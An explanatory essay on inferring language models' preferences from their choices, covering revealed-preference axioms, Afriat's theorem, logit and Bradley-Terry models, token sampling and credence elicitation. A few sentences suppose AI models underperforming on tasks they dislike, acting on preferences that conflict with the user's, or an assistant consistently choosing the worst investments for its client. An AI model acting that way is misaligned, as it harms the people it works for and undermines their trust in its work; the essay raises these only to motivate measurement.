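# Inferring AI agents' preferences from their choices: what rationality assumptions can and cannot support

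## What does it mean to infer a preference from a choice?

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from an agent's choices rather than from what the agent says about itself. Economists developed the idea in the twentieth century to study consumers through their purchases, which are recorded, unlike their feelings. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied it to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The inference usually assumes that the agent is rational in some exact sense, for example that it never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether such assumptions are too strong, and also whether they are enough to justify the inference.

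In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty language models a choice between two amounts of the same work. In one version, Task A was to alphabetize 20 words and Task B was to alphabetize 40. They instructed each model to name its choice on the first line and then complete that task. Suppose a model answers A and sorts the 20 words. What can we infer about its preferences from that choice?

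A model that picks the shorter of two tedious tasks may be averse to tedious work. But it might also favour short answers of any kind, favour whichever task is listed first, or choose differently the next time. A single choice can't distinguish these explanations, so Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the tasks, ran each pair of lengths 30 times, and offered the same kind of choice over creative work, such as inventing metaphors and crossword clues. Their claim that models avoid tedium rests on the finding that, at the same output length, the models were usually more likely to take the shorter option when the work was tedious than when it was creative.

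Knowing a model's preferences can help predict its behaviour. A model that prefers some tasks to others may steer conversations towards them, or work less hard on the rest. Preferences also matter for safety. A model acting on someone's behalf may have preferences that conflict with that person's, and a model without stable preferences can be exploited by anyone able to lead it through the right series of trades. Some philosophers also argue that AI systems may have welfare, in which case their preferences would bear on how people ought to treat them. Wang and colleagues mention that possibility but take no position on it.

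### Preferences, utilities and axioms

A preference compares options, so a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam (written Cardiff ≻ Amsterdam) ranks Cardiff higher but may like neither. An agent that is indifferent between two options (written A ∼ B) ranks them equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) follows the common practice of starting from a single relation, A ≽ B ("A is at least as good as B"), and defining the other two from it. A ≻ B means that A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and A ∼ B means that both hold.

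A menu is the set of options from which an agent chooses on one occasion, such as {sort 20 words, sort 40 words}. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, it could assign 0 to Amsterdam, 0.75 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff. If the numbers only have to represent the ranking, 1, 2 and 300 would work equally well. Utility in this sense is constructed from preferences, whereas earlier economists used the word to mean a quantity of pleasure.

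A lottery is an option that yields its outcomes with stated probabilities, such as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of a trip to Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of a trip to Amsterdam. Its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, the ticket's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the source of this example, a traveller is indifferent between the ticket and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. This puts Bangkok three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so the sizes of the numbers now matter as well as their order.

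Much of the theory turns on conditions, or axioms, that a rational agent's preferences supposedly satisfy. These are the ones that matter most:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. If A ≽ B, then for any C and any probability p, {A with probability p, otherwise C} ≽ {B with probability p, otherwise C}.

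Independence implies that a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Bangkok to one between Amsterdam and Bangkok. (The independence of irrelevant alternatives is a different condition, about what happens when a menu gains an option.) Completeness seems less plausible when the options are very unlike each other. Someone comparing the destruction of the pyramids with the extinction of the giant panda may neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent between them.

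### Samuelson's proposal and the weak axiom

Economists once explained a purchase by the pleasure the buyer expected from it. Nobody could measure that pleasure, and by the 1930s the theory assumed only that buyers mentally ranked their options. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, without reference to the mind, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never adopted that definition. They still use his method to derive a ranking from observed choices and to test whether those choices fit the axioms.

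An agent reveals X to be at least as good as Y if it chooses X from a menu that also contains Y. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, calls this direct revelation and also allows for an indirect kind. If one choice reveals X to be at least as good as Y, and another reveals Y to be at least as good as Z, an observer who assumes the agent's preferences are transitive can infer that the agent finds X at least as good as Z without having seen the two on the same menu.

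Choices produce a ranking only if they don't contradict each other. The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out one kind of contradiction: if an agent chooses X from a menu that contains Y, it never chooses Y and rejects X from any menu that contains both. Suppose a model is offered three tasks, sorting words, converting temperatures and writing metaphors, and picks metaphors. If it is then offered only sorting and metaphors, the weak axiom requires it to pick metaphors again. If it picks sorting, no strict ranking of the three tasks fits both choices, because metaphors would have to rank both above and below sorting.

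The weak axiom rules out most patterns of choice among three options. Three options make four menus with a real choice in them (the full set and three pairs), so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible patterns of single picks. Only six satisfy the axiom, one for each way of ranking the options. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, state the general result that if the record covers every menu, the choices maximise some preference ranking exactly when they satisfy the axiom.

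By the same arithmetic, one choice reveals little about an agent's preferences. If the agent chooses consistently, its pick of metaphors from the full menu leaves two of the six rankings possible, and the observer still doesn't know how it ranks sorting against temperatures. Without the assumption of consistency, the observer can't infer even that much, because the pick implies nothing about what the agent would choose from the next menu, or from the same menu tomorrow. One choice also can't test the assumption, because a contradiction requires at least two choices. An agent that picked at random would always pass a consistency test on a single menu, and would pass on all four menus a quarter of the time.

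Violations can also be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely goes without dessert when the only alternative is the last apple in the basket, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices are inconsistent if the observer describes the options as "apple" and "nothing", but consistent if the observer describes the apple in the first case as "the last piece of fruit". The inference therefore depends partly on how the observer describes the options, and an observer free to redescribe them could explain away any contradiction.

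### How a language model produces a choice

So far, the agent has made one definite choice from each menu. But language models often give different answers to the same question because of how they generate text.

A model receives a text, the prompt, and extends it by one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give the standard formula. If token i has score uᵢ, its probability is

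P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ, the temperature, is a setting that controls how far chance can override the scores. Say the letter A scores 2 and the letter B scores 1, and leave the other tokens aside. At temperature 1 the model answers A about 73 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.5 the figure is 88 per cent, at temperature 2 it is 62, and as the temperature approaches zero the higher score always wins. Wang and colleagues ran their models at temperature 1, where a lean of this size would still produce the other answer in roughly eight trials out of thirty.

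Once the model produces the letter, it continues the text from there, so an answer of "A" normally leads into Task A. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token of that reasoning is also chosen partly by chance.

Setting the temperature to zero often fails to remove the variation, though in theory it should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It traces the differences to the servers, which process many users' requests in batches. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because of rounding, the order slightly affects the total. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. Discrepancies this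 small should change a one-letter choice only when the two letters are nearly equally likely, though they can grow more over a long passage of reasoning.

An experimenter can get from a language model the probability that it will choose each option. Buchanan and Foster read this probability directly from the model's scores when they can inspect its internals, and otherwise estimate it from repeated answers. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the probabilities of the two answer letters and runs every pair of tasks in both orders, because swapping the options changes the prompt.

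### Stated and revealed preferences

Some experiments measure only stated preferences, which an agent reports, or expresses about hypothetical options without facing the consequences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), for example, gives the model descriptions of two states of the world and has it answer A or B to indicate which it would prefer. Neither state comes about as a result. In humans, stated preferences differ systematically from those revealed by choices with real consequences, which gives some reason to check whether the same is true of AI systems.

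Wang and colleagues also begin by asking the model which task it wants, and they count the answer as a revealed preference because the model then has to do the task. This follows a practice in experimental economics, where participants receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose what they prefer. On this criterion, choices in imaginary trolley problems are stated preferences, however vividly the experimenter describes the problems, and Wang and colleagues reject an earlier study's use of the word "revealed" for such choices.

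The border is not always clear. For one set of long occupational tasks, Wang and colleagues cut the models off after 300 tokens, and argue that the choice still counts because a model choosing a task does not know it will be cut off. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) went further. It told the model to select a task and do it, but stopped the output after the choice and a short justification, before any work began. Both designs rely on what the prompt leads the model to expect.

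The human version works because experimenters already know that their participants want money. A deeper difficulty with language models is that the stake is the task itself, and whether it matters to the model which task it performs is what experimenters are trying to find out. If it doesn't matter, having to do the work gives the model no reason to choose carefully. The requirement still ties the model's answer to something it goes on to do, unlike a hypothetical question.

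### Two readings of "preference"

On one reading, a preference is a summary of choice behaviour. A model prefers short sorting tasks if it tends to choose them, whatever goes on inside it. Wang and colleagues adopt this reading, partly to avoid questions about consciousness. It makes some of the axioms easier to satisfy. For example, an agent that has to pick something from every menu automatically has complete preferences, even between options as different as pandas and pyramids.

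On the other reading, a preference is a mental state that helps to cause the choice, usually together with beliefs about what each option will bring. Most philosophers understand the word this way. Rubinstein and Salant distinguish "behavioral" from "mental" preferences and use an example to show how much the two can differ. A decision maker receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in an alphabetical pile. The decision maker ignores what is in the files, always takes the one on top, and so chooses A. An observer concludes from this choice that the decision maker thinks A is the better candidate.

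Language models do something very similar. On the occupational tasks, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B, favoured the first option over the second by a factor of about 257. An experimenter who never varied the order would have recorded strong preferences among occupations when the choices mostly reflected position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it is listed. Varying the order exposes that mistake, but not the one in Rubinstein and Salant's other case, where a person has clear desires but, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, consistently acts in the way that satisfies them least. That person's choices obey the weak axiom, yet the ranking an observer infers from them is the reverse of the person's actual preferences.

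The two readings also give different answers on whether a machine can have preferences at all. Some who hold the mental view think that machines, like plants and institutions, have no state of mind behind the behaviour that an observer might describe as choice. Functionalists take an intermediate position, that a preference is whatever state plays the right part in evaluating options and producing action, whether in an animal or a machine. Researchers can at least look for such a state in a language model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern in the internal activity of two models that predicts which of two tasks they will pick. Artificially strengthening or weakening the pattern had a large effect on which task the model completed. This is evidence that the choice has an internal cause, but not that any feeling accompanies it. The paper adds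 that the preference may belong to the persona, the character that the model adopts in a conversation, and not to the model.

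## How is a utility function recovered from a record of choices?

There are two main ways to turn a record of choices into a utility function. An exact method assumes every choice reflects the agent's preferences and checks whether any utility function fits all the choices. A statistical method treats choices as partly random and estimates utilities from how often the agent picks each option.

### Purchases on a budget

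With the exact method, each choice provides the most information when the agent has a budget, because a purchase reveals something about every bundle of goods the agent could have afforded. Suppose tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2, written as prices (1, 2). An agent with 10 to spend buys two units of tea and four of coffee, written as the bundle (2, 4). When the prices change to (2, 1), the agent again has 10 to spend and buys (4, 2).

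No utility function that increases with each good fits these two purchases. At the first prices, (4, 2) would have cost 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, so the agent could have bought that bundle and a little more of each good. If it prefers more to less, it must strictly prefer (2, 4) to (4, 2). At the second prices, (2, 4) would have cost 8, so by the same reasoning it must strictly prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4), which is a contradiction.

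Suppose instead that the agent buys (4, 3) at the first prices and (3, 4) at the second. Each purchase costs 10, as before, but the other bundle would have cost 11, which the agent could not afford. Its choices therefore don't show that it prefers either bundle to the other, and the two purchases are consistent.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, applies this test to records of any length. A purchase reveals that the chosen bundle is at least as good for the agent as any other it could have afforded, and strictly better than any that would have cost less. GARP rules out chains of these comparisons that lead from a bundle back to itself and include at least one strict comparison. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note that comparing purchases in pairs is enough when there are only two goods. With three or more,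 a record can pass every pairwise comparison and still contain a longer cycle.

### Afriat's theorem

An agent that maximises an increasing utility function always satisfies GARP, because a forbidden chain would require some bundle's utility to be greater than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that some increasing utility function fits any finite record of purchases that satisfies GARP.

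The proof goes through a set of inequalities. Let xₜ be the bundle that the agent buys on occasion t, pₜ the prices it faces, and pₜ·x the cost of any bundle x at those prices. The record satisfies GARP exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of purchase t, and λₜ is the rate at which extra money would have increased that utility. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) credits this interpretation of λₜ to the economist Hal Varian. If bundle s would have been cheaper than the bundle the agent bought in purchase t, its utility must be lower by at least the saving multiplied by λₜ.

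For the conflicting purchases, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so there is no solution. For the consistent purchases, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂, and setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies them.

Any solution yields a utility function for all bundles, including those the agent never bought:

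U(x) = minₜ { uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) }.

In the example, U is the smaller of (tea + 2 × coffee − 10) and (2 × tea + coffee − 10). The formula works because no bundle the agent could have afforded on occasion t has a higher utility than xₜ, the bundle it bought. Any such bundle costs no more than xₜ, so the term for t is at most uₜ, and the minimum can't be higher. The inequalities ensure that xₜ itself has a utility of exactly uₜ.

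A computer can find the numbers quickly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) formulates the problem as N² linear constraints on 2N unknowns for N purchases, so a record of 50 purchases gives 2,500 constraints on 100 unknowns.

The theorem needs to assume that more is better. Without this assumption, a utility function that assigns every bundle the same number would fit any record, since an indifferent agent might buy anything. The theorem also assumes that goods are divisible. Dziewulski and colleagues describe an agent that cares only about how many items it gets, in a shop that sells only whole items. With 3 to spend, it can afford only one item, whether the prices are (3, 2) or (2, 3). If it buys the more expensive item both times, it violates GARP, even though it maximised its utility both times.

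Tasks offered to a language model are usually indivisible too. In 1966, Marcel Richter published a version of the theorem that replaces "affordable" with "available" and so covers menus of any kind. But it requires the observer to know every option the agent would have accepted from each menu, and a single choice shows only one of them.

### Many utility functions fit the same record

The solution to Afriat's inequalities is not unique. In the consistent example, with both λs at 1, u₂ can be anything from u₁ − 1 to u₁ + 1. Some of the resulting utility functions rank (3, 4) above (4, 3), some rank it below, and all of them fit both purchases perfectly. To learn which bundle the agent prefers, an observer has to offer another menu, such as prices of (1, 1) with a budget of 7, at which the agent could afford either.

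According to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), all the utility functions that fit a record of purchases agree on how to rank two purchased bundles only if the purchases reveal that ranking, directly or through a chain of comparisons. Any other ranking in the function a computer returns depends on which solution it happens to find. The function's values represent only an order, so they don't measure strength of preference.

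The theorem's formula gives a concave utility function, which roughly means that further units of a good add less and less utility. Any record of budget choices that fits an increasing utility function therefore also fits a concave one, so we can't tell from such a record that the agent's true utility isn't concave.

### How large is the contradiction?

A single mistaken choice can violate GARP, so researchers often report how far a record is from satisfying it. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. Under this measure, an alternative counts as affordable only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. Lowering e leaves fewer comparisons that could contradict each other. The index is the highest e at which no contradictions remain (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

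In the conflicting example, each rejected bundle would have cost 8 out of 10. Both comparisons count and contradict each other for any e above 0.8, but the contradiction disappears at 0.8, so the index is 0.8. The consistent purchases have an index of 1.

The index measures only the smallest adjustment that breaks the cycle, however large the other gaps are. An index of 0.8 therefore does not always mean that an agent wasted 20 per cent of its money, though many papers interpret it that way. This interpretation seems to fit the example, where buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost 16 instead of 20. But *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) constructs another pair of purchases with an index of 0.8 for which the same exchange saves 35 per cent.

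The index can also fail to show which of two agents is more consistent. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates every period, yet both have an index of 0.8.

*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends a narrower interpretation. If the index is 0.8, there is a utility function under which the agent could never have bought something better than what it chose while spending 20 per cent less. Echenique accepts this wording and objects mainly to looser claims about waste and to using the index to rank agents. A small difference between two language models' scores is therefore weak evidence that one has more stable preferences.

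### Utilities from choices that vary

Suppose a language model faces the same two tasks 30 times and picks A in 24 trials. It has no definite choice for the exact method to work with, but it does lean towards A. A random utility model represents that lean. Each option's utility has a fixed part, uᵢ, and a random part that changes from one occasion to the next:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ.

The agent picks the option with the highest total, and τ sets the size of the random part. The most convenient assumption is that the εs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, where a draw falls below z with probability exp(−e⁻ᶻ).

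The choice probabilities then follow in a few steps. Option i wins if, for every other option j, εⱼ is below εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ. Fix εᵢ at some value z. The probability that i wins is the product, over all the other options, of exp(−e⁻ᶻ × exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)). Multiplying by the density of εᵢ at z, which is e⁻ᶻ exp(−e⁻ᶻ), and adding up over all values of z gives

P(i) = ∫ e⁻ᶻ exp(−K e⁻ᶻ) dz, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ).

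The sum in K now includes i itself, which contributes 1. Substituting t = e⁻ᶻ turns the integral into that of e⁻ᴷᵗ from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. Rearranged, this is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

Economists call this the logit model. With only two options it becomes the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. The odds of choosing A over B are exp((u_A − u_B)/τ), so the utility difference, in units of τ, is the natural logarithm of the odds. If an agent picks A in 24 of 30 trials, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is about 1.39.

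The model can also be used to predict choices, because utility differences add up. If the agent picks B over C in 20 of 30 trials, the odds are 2 to 1 and the utility difference is 0.69. Adding this to the difference between A and B gives a difference of 2.08 between A and C, so the agent should pick A over C with odds of 8 to 1, or in about 89 per cent of trials. An experimenter can test this prediction by having the agent choose between A and C.

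*Utility Engineering* (2025) instead assumes that the random part is normally distributed. It fits this model to language models' pairwise choices and treats the quality of the fit as a measure of how coherent the preferences are. If the normal noise is the same size for every option, the predicted probability of choosing A over C is 90 per cent rather than 89, so the choice of distribution matters little for moderate preferences.

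### What the numbers mean

The choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility divided by τ. Adding 10 to every uᵢ leaves them unchanged, and so does doubling every uᵢ along with τ. So when one agent picks A at odds of 4 to 1 and another at 2 to 1, the first may have a stronger preference or just less noise in its choices.

The ratio of two utility differences does not depend on τ, provided that τ is the same for both comparisons. In the example above, the difference between A and B is twice the difference between B and C whatever the value of τ. Afriat's method cannot recover this ratio, and the extra information comes from the assumption about the noise.

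The comparisons must also link the options to one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model identifies differences only where the record contains comparisons. If an agent has chosen between A and B and between C and D, but never between an option from one pair and an option from the other, its choices don't determine the difference in utility between A and C.

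A list of fitted utilities has no entry for an option outside the record. To cover new options, researchers tie utility to the options' attributes. Buchanan and Foster do this for investments, assuming that an investment's utility is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is its expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation of the return, and β measures aversion to risk. One of their menus offers a return of 5 with a standard deviation of 10, or 12 with 20. The utilities are 5 − 125β and 12 − 544β, so a model whose choices fit the formula prefers the riskier investment if β is below 7/419, or about 0.017. A single definite choice puts a bound on β, and many choices narrow it down. Because β is a ratio of two effects, that of risk and that of return, the unknown scale cancels out.

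Buchanan and Foster tested the procedure on models with known preferences. They trained two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards β = 0.0001 and β = 0.0045, then estimated β from menus they had left out of training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456, which are close to the targets but three to four of the paper's own standard errors away. The test shows that the procedure can recover a utility of the assumed form when the agent has one. If an agent's choices followed some other rule, the procedure would still return a value for β.

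### Is token sampling a random utility model?

Language models sample tokens using the logit formula, with the token's score in place of uᵢ and the temperature in place of τ. Buchanan and Foster conclude from the derivation above that sampling has an exact random utility representation. Drawing a token from the model's probabilities gives the same distribution of answers as adding Gumbel noise to every score and taking the highest. A researcher studying an open model can read the scores and knows the exact shape of the noise, whereas a researcher studying people can't see the fixed part of utility and has to guess the shape of the noise.

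But the proof depends only on the sampling formula, so it would also hold for an untrained model with meaningless scores. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) adds Gumbel noise in the same way, as a general method of sampling from a set of probabilities, to mix tokens at random while a model reasons. Even a loaded die fits the formula if each face's score is the logarithm of its probability. We therefore can't infer that a model has preferences from the fact that its answers to one prompt fit the formula.

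Evidence of a preference has to come from several prompts, because within one prompt each token has a single score. The order of the tokens is therefore automatically transitive, and the odds between A and B don't depend on the other tokens. A new menu requires a new prompt, for which the model computes new scores, and the formula doesn't guarantee that these agree with the old ones. Buchanan and Foster therefore call the axioms "not mechanical consequences of the architecture". To test transitivity, they offer each pair from a set of three investments in a separate prompt and check whether the three answers fit one ranking.

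The scores may also reflect position bias. To remove it, Buchanan and Foster run each menu in both orders, subtract the second option's score from the first's each time, and take half the difference between the two results. If A leads B by 3 when listed first and by 1 when listed second, the results are 3 and −1, so A's lead without position bias is 2, and being listed first adds 1. This works if position adds the same amount in both orders.

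The proof covers only a single token, and Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the preferences they measure would stay the same if the model reasoned at length before answering.

### Weak tests

An agent may satisfy GARP only because the test was hard to fail. In the tea and coffee example, an agent that divided each budget at random would pass eight times out of nine. To fail, it would have to spend less than a third of its money on tea when tea was cheap and less than a third on coffee when coffee was cheap.

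Adding goods usually makes the GARP test weaker. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets and two goods in which about 82 per cent of all possible choices satisfy GARP. Adding a third good raises the figure to about 95 per cent. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases and under mild conditions on prices, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows.

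This is because every cycle includes at least one comparison with a bundle whose goods were, on average, relatively expensive at the time. The agent could have afforded that bundle only if most of the spending on it went to the few goods that were cheap. When there are many goods, random spending is almost always spread too evenly for that.

Recording more purchases makes the test only slightly harder for random spending to pass. With prices as varied as those in a set of American grocery data, Crawford and Tian find that random spending on 10 occasions passes more than 95 per cent of the time once there are 11 goods. With 50 occasions, the pass rate reaches 95 per cent at 20 goods. Choosing better budgets can make a bigger difference. With 20 goods and 25 purchases, one established laboratory design lowers the pass rate for random spending from 99 per cent to 60 per cent.

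Researchers can also assume that the goods fall into separate groups, each with its own utility. For 24 goods in groups of four, with 10 purchases, this cuts the share of random choices that pass the test from nearly 100 per cent to 7 per cent or less. But an agent that fails may still be consistent and just not divide the goods that way.

A pass rate means little unless we know how often random choices would fail the same test, so researchers usually simulate random choices on the same budgets and count the failures. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this idea to work by Gary Becker in 1962 and Stephen Bronars in 1987, and *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) used Bronars's method to check its test of a language model.

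### Rankings that are transitive by construction

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each option one number, so the fitted ranking is transitive even if the agent's choices were not. The ranking therefore can't be used to test whether those choices were transitive.

Suppose an agent compares each pair of options 30 times. It picks A over B in 24 trials, B over C in 21, and C over A in 21, so its majority choices are circular. When every pair has the same number of trials, the fitted model ranks the options by total wins. A has 33, C has 30 and B has 27, so the model ranks A above C above B, although the agent usually picked C over A and B over C. The model also predicts that the agent will pick A over C slightly more than half the time, but the agent did so in only 30 per cent of trials.

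A researcher who saw only the ranking could not detect this. They could detect it by looking at the raw choices, or by testing the model's prediction for a pair left out of the fitting. A model fitted to only the first two comparisons would predict a large majority for A over C, and the third comparison would contradict that prediction.

Rawat adds that the Bradley-Terry assumption is strictly stronger than GARP. It requires that an agent that usually picks A over B and B over C also usually picks A over C, and by the margin implied by the first two choice frequencies. A poor fit can therefore mean that the agent has no stable ranking, or only that its choices vary in a way the formula doesn't allow.

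### Using the theorems to evaluate and train AI

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes applying the exact method to AI systems on a large scale. Most ways of evaluating or training a model need labels, meaning correct answers or human judgments to compare its output with. Andrews points out that a consistency test needs only the model's own answers. A program can generate budget problems, have the model solve them, and compute the efficiency index. The index's shortfall from 1 can then serve as a score, or as a penalty during training. He makes similar proposals for probability judgments and choices under uncertainty.

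The argument for using Afriat's theorem instead of a list of separate consistency checks is that a model's choices satisfy GARP if and only if some increasing utility function fits them. If the choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same answers could show that the model isn't maximising such a function.

The efficiency index can be 1 even for a record that violates GARP. Suppose an agent spends 10 on (5, 5) at prices (1, 1), when (8, 2) would also have cost exactly 10. At prices (2, 1) it then spends 18 on (8, 2), when (5, 5) would have cost 15. These choices violate GARP, but any e below 1 removes the first comparison, so the index is still 1. Andrews proves that such exact ties almost never happen if a program draws the prices at random from a continuous range and the agent spends its whole budget and treats each problem separately.

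He suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of problems, since it's unclear why answers in different roles should agree. He would also word the same problem in several ways and count any contradictions against the model. This matters because an agent that spends every budget on the good listed first satisfies GARP as long as the order never changes, but can violate it once the order varies.

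Andrews expects such tests to be harder to pass in richer settings than in the two-good problems that researchers have mostly given to language models, partly because models can easily answer so many questions. Crawford and Tian's results suggest that researchers should enrich the settings by adding well-chosen budgets, since adding goods alone would make the test easier to pass.

Even a perfect score would not show what the model is maximising. Two models with opposite preferences can be equally consistent. For example, an assistant that reliably chose the worst investments for its client could have an efficiency index of 1. Andrews warns that a model can satisfy all the axioms while its beliefs and its utility function are both "terrible". He therefore proposes using the penalties alongside other tests and training signals, which would have to determine whether the objective is good.

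## Can choices separate what an agent wants from what it believes?

An agent that buys tea knows it will get tea, so its purchase depends only on its preferences. When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, the choice also depends on the agent's credences (its degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities). An observer then has to infer both preferences and credences from the agent's choices.

Suppose an AI system reads medical scans and decides whether to flag each patient as ill. Let p be its credence that a patient is ill, c_FP the cost it assigns to a false alarm (a false positive), and c_FN the cost it assigns to a missed case (a false negative). Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

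p > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

If the system treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold for flagging a patient is a credence in illness of 1/5, so a credence of 0.3 is enough. If it treats the two mistakes as equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, and a credence of 0.6 is enough. An observer who sees only the flag can't tell whether the system considers illness likely or puts more weight on avoiding missed cases.

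Watching the system respond to new evidence may not help either. The rule is to flag whenever the product of the odds of illness, p/(1 − p), and the cost ratio, c_FN/c_FP, exceeds 1. If we change the first cost ratio from 4 to 3.5, this product is 1.5 for both systems. A blood test result that halves the odds of illness lowers both products to 0.75, and both systems stop flagging. As long as they agree on how much each test result should shift the odds, they will always make the same decision.

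### Separating the two with a side payment

An observer can tell these systems apart by penalizing their decisions. Suppose each system counts a false alarm as a loss of 1 point. The system with a credence of 0.3 counts a missed case as a loss of 3.5 points, and the system with a credence of 0.6 counts it as a loss of 1 point. The observer first penalizes every flag, raising the penalty until the system stops flagging. The observer then penalizes only false alarms instead, again raising the penalty until the system stops.

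For the system with a credence of 0.3, flagging saves 0.3 × 3.5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.35 points on average, so it will accept a fee of up to 0.35 per flag. It expects to incur the penalty 70 per cent of the time, so it will accept a penalty of up to 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. Dividing the fee by the penalty gives 0.7, the system's credence that the patient is healthy. The other system accepts a fee of up to 0.2 and a penalty of up to 0.5, so its credence that the patient is healthy is 0.4. The observer has recovered both credences without knowing either system's costs.

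The method assumes that a point matters equally to the system whether or not the patient is ill. Suppose points matter 3.5 times as much to the first system when the patient is ill, while its other losses stay the same. It will then stop at a fee of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.5, exactly like the second system, and the observer will wrongly infer that its credence is 0.6. More bets in points cannot reveal the mistake, because the system's choices depend only on the product of how likely it thinks each state is and how much a point matters to it in that state.

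### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage developed this kind of measurement into a general theorem. The theorem starts from a set of states, which are ways the world might be, and a set of consequences, which describe everything the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The only information the theorem uses about the agent is its ranking of acts.

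Savage infers credences from that ranking by comparing bets. If an agent would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, it thinks rain is more likely. This works only if the prize is equally valuable in both events, and Savage's axioms require the ranking to behave as if it were. They also require the ranking to be complete and transitive, and to ignore states in which the two acts being compared have the same consequence. The states must also be finely divisible, which one can arrange by including the results of a long series of coin tosses in their descriptions.

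If the ranking meets these conditions, the theorem gives exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale. The agent always ranks acts by their expected utility under these two functions.

Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences about every act, including impossible ones. The diagnosis example has two states (ill and healthy) and four consequences (an illness caught, an illness missed, a false alarm, and a healthy patient left alone), which gives 4² = 16 acts. The system can perform two of them, by flagging the patient or not. Two more are at least conceivable: flagging exactly the patients who are ill, and flagging exactly those who are healthy. The other twelve are impossible because they assign a state a consequence that cannot occur in it, such as missing the illness of a healthy patient.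 These twelve include all four constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state.

Elliott (2021) points out in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that constant acts become more plausible the fewer distinctions an agent makes among outcomes. If the scan system cared only about points, "gain ten points whether or not the patient is ill" would be a plausible constant act. Elliott adds that most of us care about too many things for this to justify the assumption in general.

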